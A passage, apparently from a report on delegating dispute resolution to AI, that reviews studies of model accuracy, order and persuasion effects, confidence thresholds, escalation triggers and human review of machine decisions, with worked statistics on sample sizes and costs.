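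A better but more expensive method is to have several experts decide the same files independently and compare the AI's decisions with the majority's. Suppose three adjudicators each get 5% of cases wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will then be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. The gain is smaller if the adjudicators tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they trained in the same office.

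A second language model could do the marking for almost nothing, but it may mark badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average they scored 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners', who warned that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A marker that misses this would approve plausible but flawed answers, which an institution most needs to catch.

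### When adjudicators disagree

Even a perfect machine would sometimes disagree with a single human adjudicator, because she is sometimes wrong. If disputes have two possible outcomes and she picks the wrong one in 5% of cases, a perfect machine would agree with her 95% of the time. A machine that errs in 8% of cases, independently of her, would disagree with her in about 12%, made up of 7.6% where only the machine is wrong and 4.6% where only she is. A tester who treated her decisions as correct would therefore overstate the machine's error rate by about half.

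Human disagreement can be far larger than that. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Asylum decisions often depend on whether the applicant is believable, so we can't infer from this gap how much people would disagree about parcel disputes. But no machine could have matched both judges, so an institution that wants its system to match human deciders, as the American Arbitration Association does, first has to find out how often those people agree with each other.

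Reversal rates are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *Mathews* gave two, one for appealed decisions and one for all decisions, but neither was an error rate. Some people who received a wrong decision never appealed, and the officials who heard the appeals could also be wrong.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study in which AI re-marked exams in four law subjects. The AI's marks correlated strongly with the professors' original marks, sometimes almost as strongly as the professors' own second marks did when they re-marked the exams after some time. Marking an exam differs from deciding a dispute, but in both, AI can hardly agree with a person more reliably than that person agrees with themselves.

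Models tend to be more consistent than people, but that doesn't make them more accurate. A program that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent, and wrong whenever a refund was due. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark because nobody could prove which sentence was right. Consistency is still valuable in itself, since a litigant's outcome shouldn't depend on who handles the case.

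### Posner and Saran's experiments

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges responded to the defendant's good or bad qualities, though only at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

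With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges would have seen each version, so a few unusual judges could have changed the human result. The experiment shows which features of a case affect a decision but doesn't measure accuracy, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether sympathy should affect a decision.

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a question that does have a right answer. When a dispute has links to several places, a court must first choose which place's law applies. Some courts use a fixed rule to make that choice, and others use a looser standard. GPT made no mistakes under either the rule or the standard. Judges made mistakes under both, though they followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, a difference that was not statistically significant.

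This is good evidence that a language model can apply a legal test correctly when somebody has already set out the facts. It is weaker evidence about standards in general, because the researchers could count mistakes under the standard only by treating one answer as correct, and a tenant's claim for "reasonable redress" often has no single correct answer. Running one scenario hundreds of times also tests only that scenario.

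Posner doubts that the models' strictness is a virtue in a judge. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. The objection is weaker for some routine disputes. A parking adjudicator outside London isn't allowed to consider mitigating circumstances, so whoever decides those cases is supposed to ignore sympathy.

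### Insurance claims and domain names

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of real disputes. One set was motor insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission. The other came from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where trademark owners complain that somebody has registered a web address too close to their brand. The researchers designed the system to assist a human decider, but their results show how often it would have picked the winner on its own.

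The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Each model received a summary of the agreed facts, the disputed points and both sides' arguments, but not the decision. In the simplest version, the model only named the stronger party. In another, it also ruled on each demand, such as a demand for interest. In the most elaborate, it first rated every argument as strong or weak. The researchers also took a majority vote of the three models.

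| | Motor insurance | Domain names |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes tested | 104 | 351 |
| Winner: always naming the side that usually wins | 66% | 67% |
| Winner: best result from the models | 80% | 73% |
| Single demands: always giving the commoner ruling | 60% | 58% |
| Single demands: best result from the models | 63% | 63% |

The first and third rows of percentages matter as much as the others. A program that always named the trademark owner as the winner would be right in 67% of the domain-name disputes. When Mistral rated the arguments first, it named the trademark owner in all but two disputes and also scored 67%. Llama, in a version that scored 72%, correctly identified only 31% of the disputes that the other side had won. If it had decided those cases, more than two-thirds of the people who were entitled to keep their web address would have lost it.

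The higher figure for insurance, 80%, is the best of 12 results on only 104 disputes. Sampling error alone is about eight points either way, and choosing the best result afterwards inflates the figure. On single demands, which decide how much money changes hands, the models barely beat the constant guess.

Some of the answers used to score the predictions also came from the models. For the insurance disputes, the three models read each decision and voted on who had won, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the ruling on each demand. Reading an outcome is easier than predicting one, but any labelling error would make a correct prediction count as wrong.

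The researchers traced some of the wrong predictions to errors in the summary, such as listing the policyholder's argument as the insurer's, and others to faulty reasoning. In a dispute over a vehicle submerged in a flood, for example, GPT-4o-mini dismissed the insurer's claim that the owner had taken no proper precautions, while Mistral accepted it and correctly predicted the winner.

All three models were small even by 2025 standards, and the researchers chose them partly because hardware and money were limited. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how well the best current systems would do on the same disputes. But a newer or larger model would not necessarily do better. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model three times the size of another was right on only 44 of 105 claims that the evidence supported, while the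 smaller one was right on 72. The larger model answered far more often that it lacked enough information.

Some research on consumer disputes predicts whether the two sides will settle, rather than what the right decision would be. *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026) did this using 10,307 financial complaints. One of its methods gave a language model the new complaint along with the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. A bank may settle a weak claim to avoid the trouble of fighting it, so even a perfect forecast of settlement wouldn't show who should have won.

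### Does it matter who goes first?

A decision shouldn't depend on whether the tenant's or the landlord's submission appears first in the file. Testers can swap the order and see whether the outcome changes, even if they don't know the right answer.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 models or model versions on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Other models wrote the arguments. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14–17% for GPT-5.1 and 16–18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The worst result was 58%, from GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin each time.

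Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But in almost every model, the swap had a substantially larger effect than this randomness. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant preference for the first or the second party. GPT-5-nano chose the first party 51% of the time, so an auditor who looked only at win rates would have thought it fair.

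Suttle and Lillis deliberately used hard appeals and didn't test easy ones. They expect competent deciders to agree on easy questions whatever the parties argue. The decision on a claim for a parcel that everyone agrees never arrived should change much less often, but an institution would need to run the swap on its own cases to know.

The order of the evidence also affects the judgments of both models and people. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. Each model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. In some trials, the model or person also gave a rating halfway through. The table shows the average final rating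 when the incriminating part came first and when it came last.

| | One rating, at the end | An extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5, then 4.8 | 4.2, then 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.8, then 5.0 | 4.8, then 5.4 |
| People | 4.5, then 5.4 | 4.0, then 5.8 |

GPT-5.2, its predecessor and the human participants all gave more weight to what they read last, but GPT-5.2 did so least. Both models now have successors, which may show even less of this effect.

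The halfway rating made the order effect larger for all of them. This is a reason for care with systems that analyse a dispute issue by issue, as the AI Arbitrator does, because an early conclusion might influence later ones. However, the experiment used guilt ratings, so the same effect can't be assumed in a construction claim without testing.

Changing the instructions did not reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, but the same instruction made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased the effect by about 0.4 points. An institution therefore has to retest instructions that worked for one model when it switches to another.

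### Better-written submissions

Suttle and Lillis also measured how much a decision depends on who wrote the arguments. They gave each side's case to stronger and weaker models at random, so if the quality of the writing made no difference, each writer would win half the time. The better writer typically won between 58% and 71% of trials, depending on which model judged. When the strongest writer faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

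A judge should respond to good arguments, so part of this effect is healthy. To see how much, the researchers gave one copy of a writing model the arguments from the real appeal and matched it against a copy without them. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore explains some of the advantage, and style may explain much of the rest. If a landlord uses the newest model to write its reply and the tenant uses an old free one, the landlord could gain an advantage unrelated to the facts about the damp.

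It also matters whether a party can argue with a decision already made. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments and then showed it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, reached the opposite result in 11% of trials when the argument came in a fresh request and in 55% when it came as a reply to the model's own decision. For GPT-5.1 on its medium setting, the rate fell from 17% in a fresh request to 11% in a reply. A marketplace that let disappointed sellers reply to decisions by a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reward those who kept arguing.

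The form of the question can also change the result. Under the simplest instructions, Mistral picked the right winner in 44% of the motor-insurance disputes, well below the constant guess. When it had to rate the arguments first, it got 77% right. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to read the same legal text very differently, and that the models' readings matched people's only weakly to moderately. A test result therefore applies only to a model with the instructions used in the test, and an office that later edits those instructions is using an untested system.

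Changing the model can matter even more. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* compared models' advice on whether to break a contract. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. A gap that wide is hard to dismiss, even though Rizner works for a company that sells legal software and advising a client is a different job from deciding a dispute.

A party's name should have no effect on the award. The chatbot that gave salary advice for lawyers with names like Tamika and Todd suggested about 4% more for Todd. An institution can run the same check on repair complaints by changing only the tenant's name, or by putting the same facts in less fluent English, and comparing the awards. A 4% difference is only £12 on a £300 award, which would be hard to notice in one, but it would show up in the average of a few thousand cases.

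### How many test cases are enough?

A system that decides 300 test cases without an error may still have an error rate of about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. By convention, statisticians rule out only error rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so 300 cases are just enough to rule out a rate of 1%. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives approximately the highest error rate that the test can't rule out. To rule out rates above 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 cases with no errors.

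The rule leaves more uncertainty about rare types of case. If 5% of small housing complaints conceal a serious danger, as in the earlier illustration, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 such complaints. A system that gets all 15 right could still be wrong in as many as 18% of dangerous cases. The only remedy is to deliberately collect many more dangerous cases.

Comparing a machine with people takes larger samples still. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two error rates. A standard approximation for the number of cases each side must decide is:

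*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For error rates of 8% and 5%, *n* is about 1,055 cases each for the machine and the people. For 6% and 5%, it is about 8,150 each. In the earlier cost example, cutting the machine's error rate from 8% to 6% tripled the break-even loss. An institution whose test was too small to tell 8% from 6% could easily set its value limit thousands of pounds too high or too low.

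Testing the machine and the person on the same files can reduce the number of files needed. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is more accurate, so the comparison depends on the cases where only one of them errs. If those make up 6% of the files, about 520 files are enough to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 5%. The reduction disappears if the machine and the person make unrelated mistakes.

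Small tests are even less informative when a model's answers are unstable. In the fact-checking study, reordering the material changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of 300 claims. With that much instability, a test of 300 cases can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 percentage points or more between two systems, so a two-point improvement on such a sample may be noise.

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble future cases. Three hundred passengers delayed by the same storm are closer to one test case than to 300, because a system that misjudges the storm will get all of them wrong.

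### Cases missing from the archive

An archive of past decisions leaves out disputes that the parties settled or abandoned, and those disputes aren't a random selection. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, argues that people tend to settle when both sides can see who would win, which leaves judges with a disproportionate share of close cases. A system tested on those cases might do better on the easier mix it would receive in use. But abandoned claims may come from people who couldn't explain themselves or find their receipts, and a system built without examples of such claims might do worse. Nobody can tell from the archive which effect is larger.

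Researchers often narrow the archive further. For the motor-insurance set, Pawar and colleagues dropped the 15% of disputes that had no clear winner. They also kept only 351 of the 3,681 domain-name disputes, those in which the domain holder had answered the complaint. That was sensible, since an undefended case involves little judgment, but it shows how much the choice of cases affects a score. If trademark owners won all 3,330 excluded disputes, a program that always named the trademark owner would have scored about 97% on the full set, compared with 67% on the contested disputes.

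The inputs were also unusually clean. Each summary came from a written decision, in which a judge had already sorted the arguments and described the facts, perhaps in a way that supported the result. That helps a model even when the result is removed. A tenant's own complaint might be four angry pages that mention the child's cough once. The domain-name decisions had also been on a public website since 2021, so some may have been in the models' training data, and correct answers in those cases could reflect memorization rather than prediction.

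A fairer test would use new disputes as they arrive. The system and a panel of adjudicators would decide each dispute separately, using the documents the parties actually sent, before anyone knows which disputes will settle. This would cost far more than using an archive, because somebody has to pay adjudicators to decide disputes that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Even this test would not capture how some people will tailor their submissions to the machine once they know it will decide.

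### Why results don't carry over

A good result in one category is weak evidence about another, even if the model and the instructions stay the same. When Mistral rated the arguments first, it beat the constant guess by 11 points on motor insurance but only matched it on domain names. The majority vote of the three models beat the guess by 14 points on motor insurance and by 4 on domain names. Both categories involve two parties, written arguments and a clear winner, so a manager could reasonably have expected similar results.

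The difference may come from the disputes, the data or the models. Pawar and colleagues found that all three models leaned towards the trademark owner, but left the cause for later work. Without knowing the cause, an institution can't predict where else a system will lean.

Disputes that look the same can fall under different law, so a model that has learned how English adjudicators treat parking tickets may wrongly apply their approach to an appeal in Scotland. The evidence can differ too, and a model's success in *Silicon Formalism* does not show how well it would judge photographs of damp.

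## Which cases inside a suitable category should go back to a person?

Even in a category that suits AI, some cases need a person. An institution can set a confidence threshold and send back any case where the system's confidence falls below it. It can also set fixed triggers, which send back certain types of case however confident the system is.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea of a threshold comes from pattern recognition, for example machines that read handwritten digits. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when such a machine should give no answer. A person then has to read the digit, but a mistake would be worse. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which giving no answer is treated as a fifth as bad as a mistake. In that case, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80%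 likely to be right.

Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost. In a dispute, the person who takes over can also be wrong, so what matters is how much more likely the machine is to err. This applies the cost formula for a whole category to a single case. Hand the case back if:

(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *C*

Here *m* is the machine's chance of error in this case, *h* is the person's, *L* is the loss if the decision is wrong, and *C* is the extra cost of using a person.

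Suppose a person costs £80 per case and gets 10% of the difficult cases wrong. With £1,000 at stake, a case should go back to a person once the machine's chance of error passes 10% + 80/1,000 = 18%. With £10,000 at stake, the limit falls to 10.8%. With £200 at stake, it reaches 50%, and a machine with accurate probabilities is never more than 50% likely to be wrong about a two-way choice, because otherwise it would choose the other side. On these figures, the machine's doubt alone never justifies paying £80 for a person to decide a dispute over £40 headphones.

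A rule that ignores the person's own mistakes sends too many cases back. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study from the legal AI company JudicialMind, sets the threshold for sending a case back by dividing the cost of review by the cost of a mistake. In the £1,000 dispute, that rule would send back any case where the AI has more than an 8% chance of error. When that chance is between 8% and 10%, the institution would pay £80 for a person's decision that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

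Saka also points out that the limit should depend on which mistake the system might make. If wrongly closing a mould complaint does £5,000 of harm on average, the system should pass any closure with more than an 11.6% chance of being wrong to a person. If wrongly ordering an inspection wastes only a £150 fee, the system can order inspections by itself.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and should also lower the error rate among those cases. A graph of that error rate against coverage is called a risk-coverage curve. If the curve is flat, the confidence score is useless for choosing which cases to send to a person, because the system is wrong as often in high-confidence cases as in low-confidence ones.

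Suppose a system decides 10,000 disputes. It gets 2% wrong of the 8,000 where its confidence is highest and 20% wrong of the other 2,000, which makes 160 + 400 = 560 errors. If people decide those 2,000 instead and get 10% wrong, the total falls to 160 + 200 = 360. At £80 a case, the institution spends £160,000 to avoid 200 errors, or £800 per error avoided.

The system's own error rate is now 2%, but 3.6% of all parties get a wrong decision. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI systems before companies deploy them, therefore measures the human review path as part of the system.

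The average of £800 hides a large spread. The table splits the 2,000 cases into four groups of 500, again with invented error rates.

| Machine's error rate | Errors avoided by using people | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 110 | £364 |
| 22% | 60 | £667 |
| 15% | 25 | £1,600 |
| 11% | 5 | £8,000 |

If a wrong decision costs the loser £1,000, only the first two groups should go back to a person. Someone who looked only at the average would send back all four, spending £80,000 on the last two to avoid £30,000 of harm.

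### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is, but the answer is often useless. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several scores on a task in which four open models chose the better of two chatbot answers. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

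| Source of the score | Result across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 45–50% |
| The probability the model assigns to its verdict | 66–80% |
| Whether the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places | 66–77% |
| The average probability over both orders | 69–82% |

Averaging a model's probabilities across both orders of the submissions suits disputes well, since the order can change who wins. If a model gives the tenant a 90% chance of winning when her submission comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which is a better guide to the model's uncertainty than the 90%. This method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

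Running a model several times gives another score for deciding which cases should go back to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) ran a model five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's past choices, and combined the probabilities from the five runs. With GPT-4-turbo, the resulting score ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one 72–76% of the time. Badshah and colleagues got only 59–69% when they used the same method with two smaller models.

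Requiring more agreement among model votes does not always help. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a panel of model votes predicted which of two versions of a product would do better in a trial. Requiring a clear margin between the votes cut the share of cases the panel decided from 100% to 49% and roughly doubled its agreement with the real results, corrected for chance. Requiring unanimity cut the share to 25% and did not improve agreement with the results any further.

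A separate model can also check the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) splits a scientific claim into conditions and scores how far the evidence supports or contradicts each one. For the headphones, the conditions might be that the buyer paid, that the parcel never arrived and that she complained in time. The method takes its overall confidence from the most clear-cut condition. A refund requires every condition to hold, so taking the confidence from the least clear-cut one would be safer.

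### How to set the threshold

A score of 0.9 does not mean that the model is right 90% of the time. To find out what it does mean, an institution needs cases that people have already decided. Jung and colleagues used about 500 in most of their tests and set the threshold as follows:

1. Run the model on the labelled cases and record each verdict and its score.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of missing that target, also 10% here.
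3. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the errors among the cases that pass it, and work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
4. Relax the threshold in small steps, and stop before that plausible maximum goes above the target.

The third step allows for chance. If 100 cases pass and the model gets five wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. That meets a 10% target, but a sixth error would raise the plausible maximum to just over 10%.

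Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, asking models to choose the one that people preferred. A cheap model went first and passed doubtful pairs to a better one, and the last model could leave a pair undecided. With a target of 90% agreement with people, the models decided 56% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. When the researchers instead accepted any choice to which GPT-4 itself gave a probability above 0.9, it decided 90% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of the trials.

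The models tended to decline the pairs that people also found hard. In a similar test on chatbot answers, human raters agreed with the majority 82% of the time on the declined pairs and 90% on the others. This suggests that people will make more mistakes on the cases sent back to them than on an average case.

### Results since 2024

Newer methods control errors well, but under strict error targets the model decides few cases. In *SCOPE*, the models would have got 12–27% of the comparisons wrong if they had decided them all. With a 10% target, their error rates on the comparisons they did decide were 9.7–9.9%, and they decided 25% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. For the largest model on the hardest of the three main datasets, tightening the target from 10% to 5% cut the share it decided from 54% to 7%.

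Sometimes more evidence can settle the doubt without a person. In Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model checks whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and it declines only if it is still unsure. With a 20% error target, this raised the share of answers one model judged from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. With a 5% target, the share was never above 21%, and in many tests it was zero. The main results relied on another model to label the answers as right or wrong.

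The equivalent step in a dispute would be to ask the parties for a missing document before sending the file to a person. But more evidence can also increase doubt, as the web search did in 14–29% of the cases.

Confidence scores become less reliable when there are more than two possible outcomes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked models to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 texts. With 20 texts, higher confidence was a much poorer sign that people would agree with the model's choice. The problem largely went away when the options were first narrowed to a shortlist. A system that chooses compensation for a repair from 20 possible sums could have the same problem, and might do better if it first picked a range.

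Saka came closest to testing real disputes, using 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted whether the court had found a violation. It decided 14% of the cases with 96.8% accuracy, only 7 percentage points better than always predicting a violation (89.8%). It handed back the other 86%, including 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong, but handing back the same share at random would have caught about 86% of those errors.

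The two language models in the study scored only 200 cases, so the results for all 1,000 come from a program that counts words. For the rarer outcome, in which the court found no violation, the error rate exceeded its limit in 46% of the trials. There were too few such cases to set a reliable threshold.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

These guarantees hold only if the new cases and the labelled ones are like random draws from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this condition by setting the threshold on answers from one group of chatbots and applying it to answers from another. Coverage fell slightly, but the method still met its target more than 90% of the time.

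Disputes can change over time. If a carrier starts delivering to lockers, the threshold will still be based on labelled cases about doorstep deliveries. Parties may also tailor their submissions to the system. Every threshold therefore needs to be rechecked as the cases change.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across the cases the system decides. Suppose it decides 10,000 repair complaints and meets a 5% error target exactly. It could still be wrong on 24% of the 500 complaints written in poor English and 4% of the rest. Checking that group separately would require enough labelled complaints in poor English.

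### Confident about an incomplete file

A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when evidence is missing from the file. Suppose the carrier's scan shows a delivery and the buyer writes only that her headphones never came, but her neighbour has a phone video of the driver walking away with the parcel. Five runs of the model might all favour the seller because they rely on the same scan, and no score based on the file can take the video into account.

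The system could let the model answer "I don't know". *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from a threshold because the model learns in training when to choose that answer, whereas an institution sets the threshold afterwards and can change it. Models seem to use the option too little. In a sample of 200 responses from *AgentAbstain* (2026), half the tasks called for an AI agent to hold back, but only about 32% of the responses held back. According to research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, large models tend to give a wrong answer when they lack the information for a right one.

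Models also judge claims true or false when the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four recent models 150 factual claims labelled in a dataset as having conflicting evidence. Even when the instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and included three examples of it, the models classified 21–48% of the claims as true or false. With simpler instructions, the range rose to 59–64%.

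Confidence was not a reliable sign of the problem. An earlier panel of three models rejected the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen with an average confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included an exception for some patients with lung disease. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

When Xu asked in a fresh request whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. A dispute system could catch some of these errors by asking that question separately and handing the case back to a person if the answer is yes.

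### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its verdict. The table applies four of them to the running examples.

| Trigger | Missing headphones | Parking appeal | Damp flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability or danger | The parcel also contained medicine | A passenger had collapsed | A baby sleeps in the room |
| Alleged fraud or discrimination | The seller calls the buyer's video a fake | The owner says someone cloned the number plate | The tenant says the landlord neglects foreign tenants |
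| New legal point | A drone left the parcel on a roof | The council has introduced a new type of bay | The complaint is about a newly regulated hazard |
| Conflicting evidence | A video contradicts the delivery scan | A receipt and the payment log show different times | Two surveyors disagree about the cause |

Cases involving danger need a separate rule that sends them to a person, because the sum claimed may not reveal the danger. The form should ask every tenant to list who lives in the home, since some won't think to mention a baby. A parking case in which a passenger collapsed should go back to the council, which can be lenient.

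Cases that involve an allegation of fraud or discrimination should go back to a person. In a fraud case, the losing party may lose a job or a reputation as well as money. In a discrimination case, the model may share the bias that the tenant complains of. If past decision-makers shared it too, the labelled cases would have the biased answer marked as correct, and the threshold would not protect the tenant.

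A case that raises a new legal point should go back to a person, because it has no close match among the labelled cases and the system's error rate on it is unknown. Someone also has to consider whether the law should develop, as it did when delayed passengers won compensation in *Sturgeon*. The system can check for known changes, such as the date a new hazard rule takes effect, but it will be worse at noticing an argument that nobody has made before.

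A conflict over the facts should send a case back to a person only when there is separate evidence on both sides, such as a delivery scan and a video. Every buyer who says that a parcel never arrived contradicts the delivery scan, so sending back every case with a conflict would send back the whole category.

The fifth trigger is a party's request for a person. Someone who asks may know that the file is missing something, or may find it hard to explain the problem in writing. But a landlord could also ask just to delay a repair. The institution can discourage this by requiring urgent work to go ahead while the case waits.

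### The cost of too many triggers

Each trigger may sound sensible, but together they can send much of the caseload back to a person. If five triggers each apply independently to 10% of cases, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of cases go back. With ten such triggers, 65% do. Real triggers overlap, which lowers these figures, but requests alone could send back many cases. At the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, about a fifth of adjudicators' decisions in 2025–26 followed a hearing by telephone or video.

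Suppose the cases that meet the five triggers are no harder than average. In the example of 10,000 disputes, the machine gets 5.6% of all cases wrong. If people get 5% of ordinary cases wrong, handing back 4,095 cases costs about £328,000 and avoids only 25 errors. That is about £13,300 per error avoided, compared with £800 when cases were selected using the threshold.

The extra cases also take staff time away from the others. An office with enough staff to spend 40 minutes on each of 2,000 cases would have under 20 minutes for each of 4,095. If staff still spent 40 minutes on each, a queue would form, and the tenant with the baby would wait behind hundreds of routine complaints.

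A danger trigger can be worth its cost even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 repair complaints involve a hidden serious danger, and the trigger catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It sends 1,400 cases to a person, 450 of them dangerous, at a cost of £112,000, or about £250 for each dangerous case found. If the AI would get 20% of the dangerous cases wrong, a person would get 10% wrong, and each mistake does £50,000 of harm, then sending a dangerous case to a person avoids £5,000 of harm on average. The other 50 dangerous complaints stay with the AI unless something else flags them.

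An institution can test its triggers for sending cases to a person by having the AI draft a decision in those cases, hiding the draft from the person, and comparing the two decisions. It can drop a trigger if the decisions almost never differ and the trigger doesn't guard against a rare but serious harm.

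## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

The fifth criterion for delegation is human review. Thresholds and triggers send some cases to people, but the machine will get some of the remaining cases wrong, and someone has to catch those mistakes. The two main safeguards are human approval of every draft before it is issued and human review on request.

### What each safeguard can catch

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong (the figures for 1,000 drafts in this section are all illustrative). A reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong drafts corrects 20. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct drafts, she adds about 10 errors. About 40 decisions are still wrong, so reviewing all 1,000 has removed only about 10 errors.

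The reviewer's own mistakes matter more as the machine improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, the same reviewer corrects four and spoils about ten, which leaves 16 errors instead of 10. The change in the error rate is:

errors removed = *c* × *e* − *s* × (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of sound drafts she spoils. If *c* is 40% and *s* is 1%, prior approval does more harm than good when *e* is below about 2.4%.

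If a person reviews decisions only on request, and one in ten parties whose cases were wrongly decided asks, the reviewer sees five of the 50 errors. Even if the reviewer corrects all five, 45 remain. About one in five would have to ask for review on request to leave as few errors as prior approval, which leaves 40.

Approving every draft and reviewing decisions on request catch different mistakes. Someone who approves drafts can see that the system misread a date, but can't know that the buyer's neighbour has a video of the driver walking off with the headphones. The buyer may know, and can say so when asking for a review. The reviewer also has more time for each case. Checking 1,000 drafts for six minutes each takes 100 hours. If only 25 parties ask for a review, the reviewer can spend four hours on each case in the same time.

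Neither safeguard is much use against a slight bias, such as a £12 gap between awards to tenants with different names, because no single award looks wrong to the reviewer or the tenant.

### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias in 150 members of the public in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, with help from what they believed was an AI system. In the third case, the system's assessment contradicted the statements.

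In the case the system got wrong, 66% of participants who judged it before seeing the system's assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. The effect was reversed in the two cases the system got right, where 63% of those who saw its assessment first got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This benefit is one reason an office might not notice that seeing the assessment first misleads reviewers when the system is wrong.

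When asked to confirm or change the wrong assessment, only 25 of the 150 people kept it, but another 67 changed it to "medium" instead of the answer that the statements supported. A reviewer of compensation awards could similarly raise a mistaken £100 to £200 when the right figure was £300.

These were laypeople who faced no legal consequences. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies that found judges also anchor on a suggested starting point.

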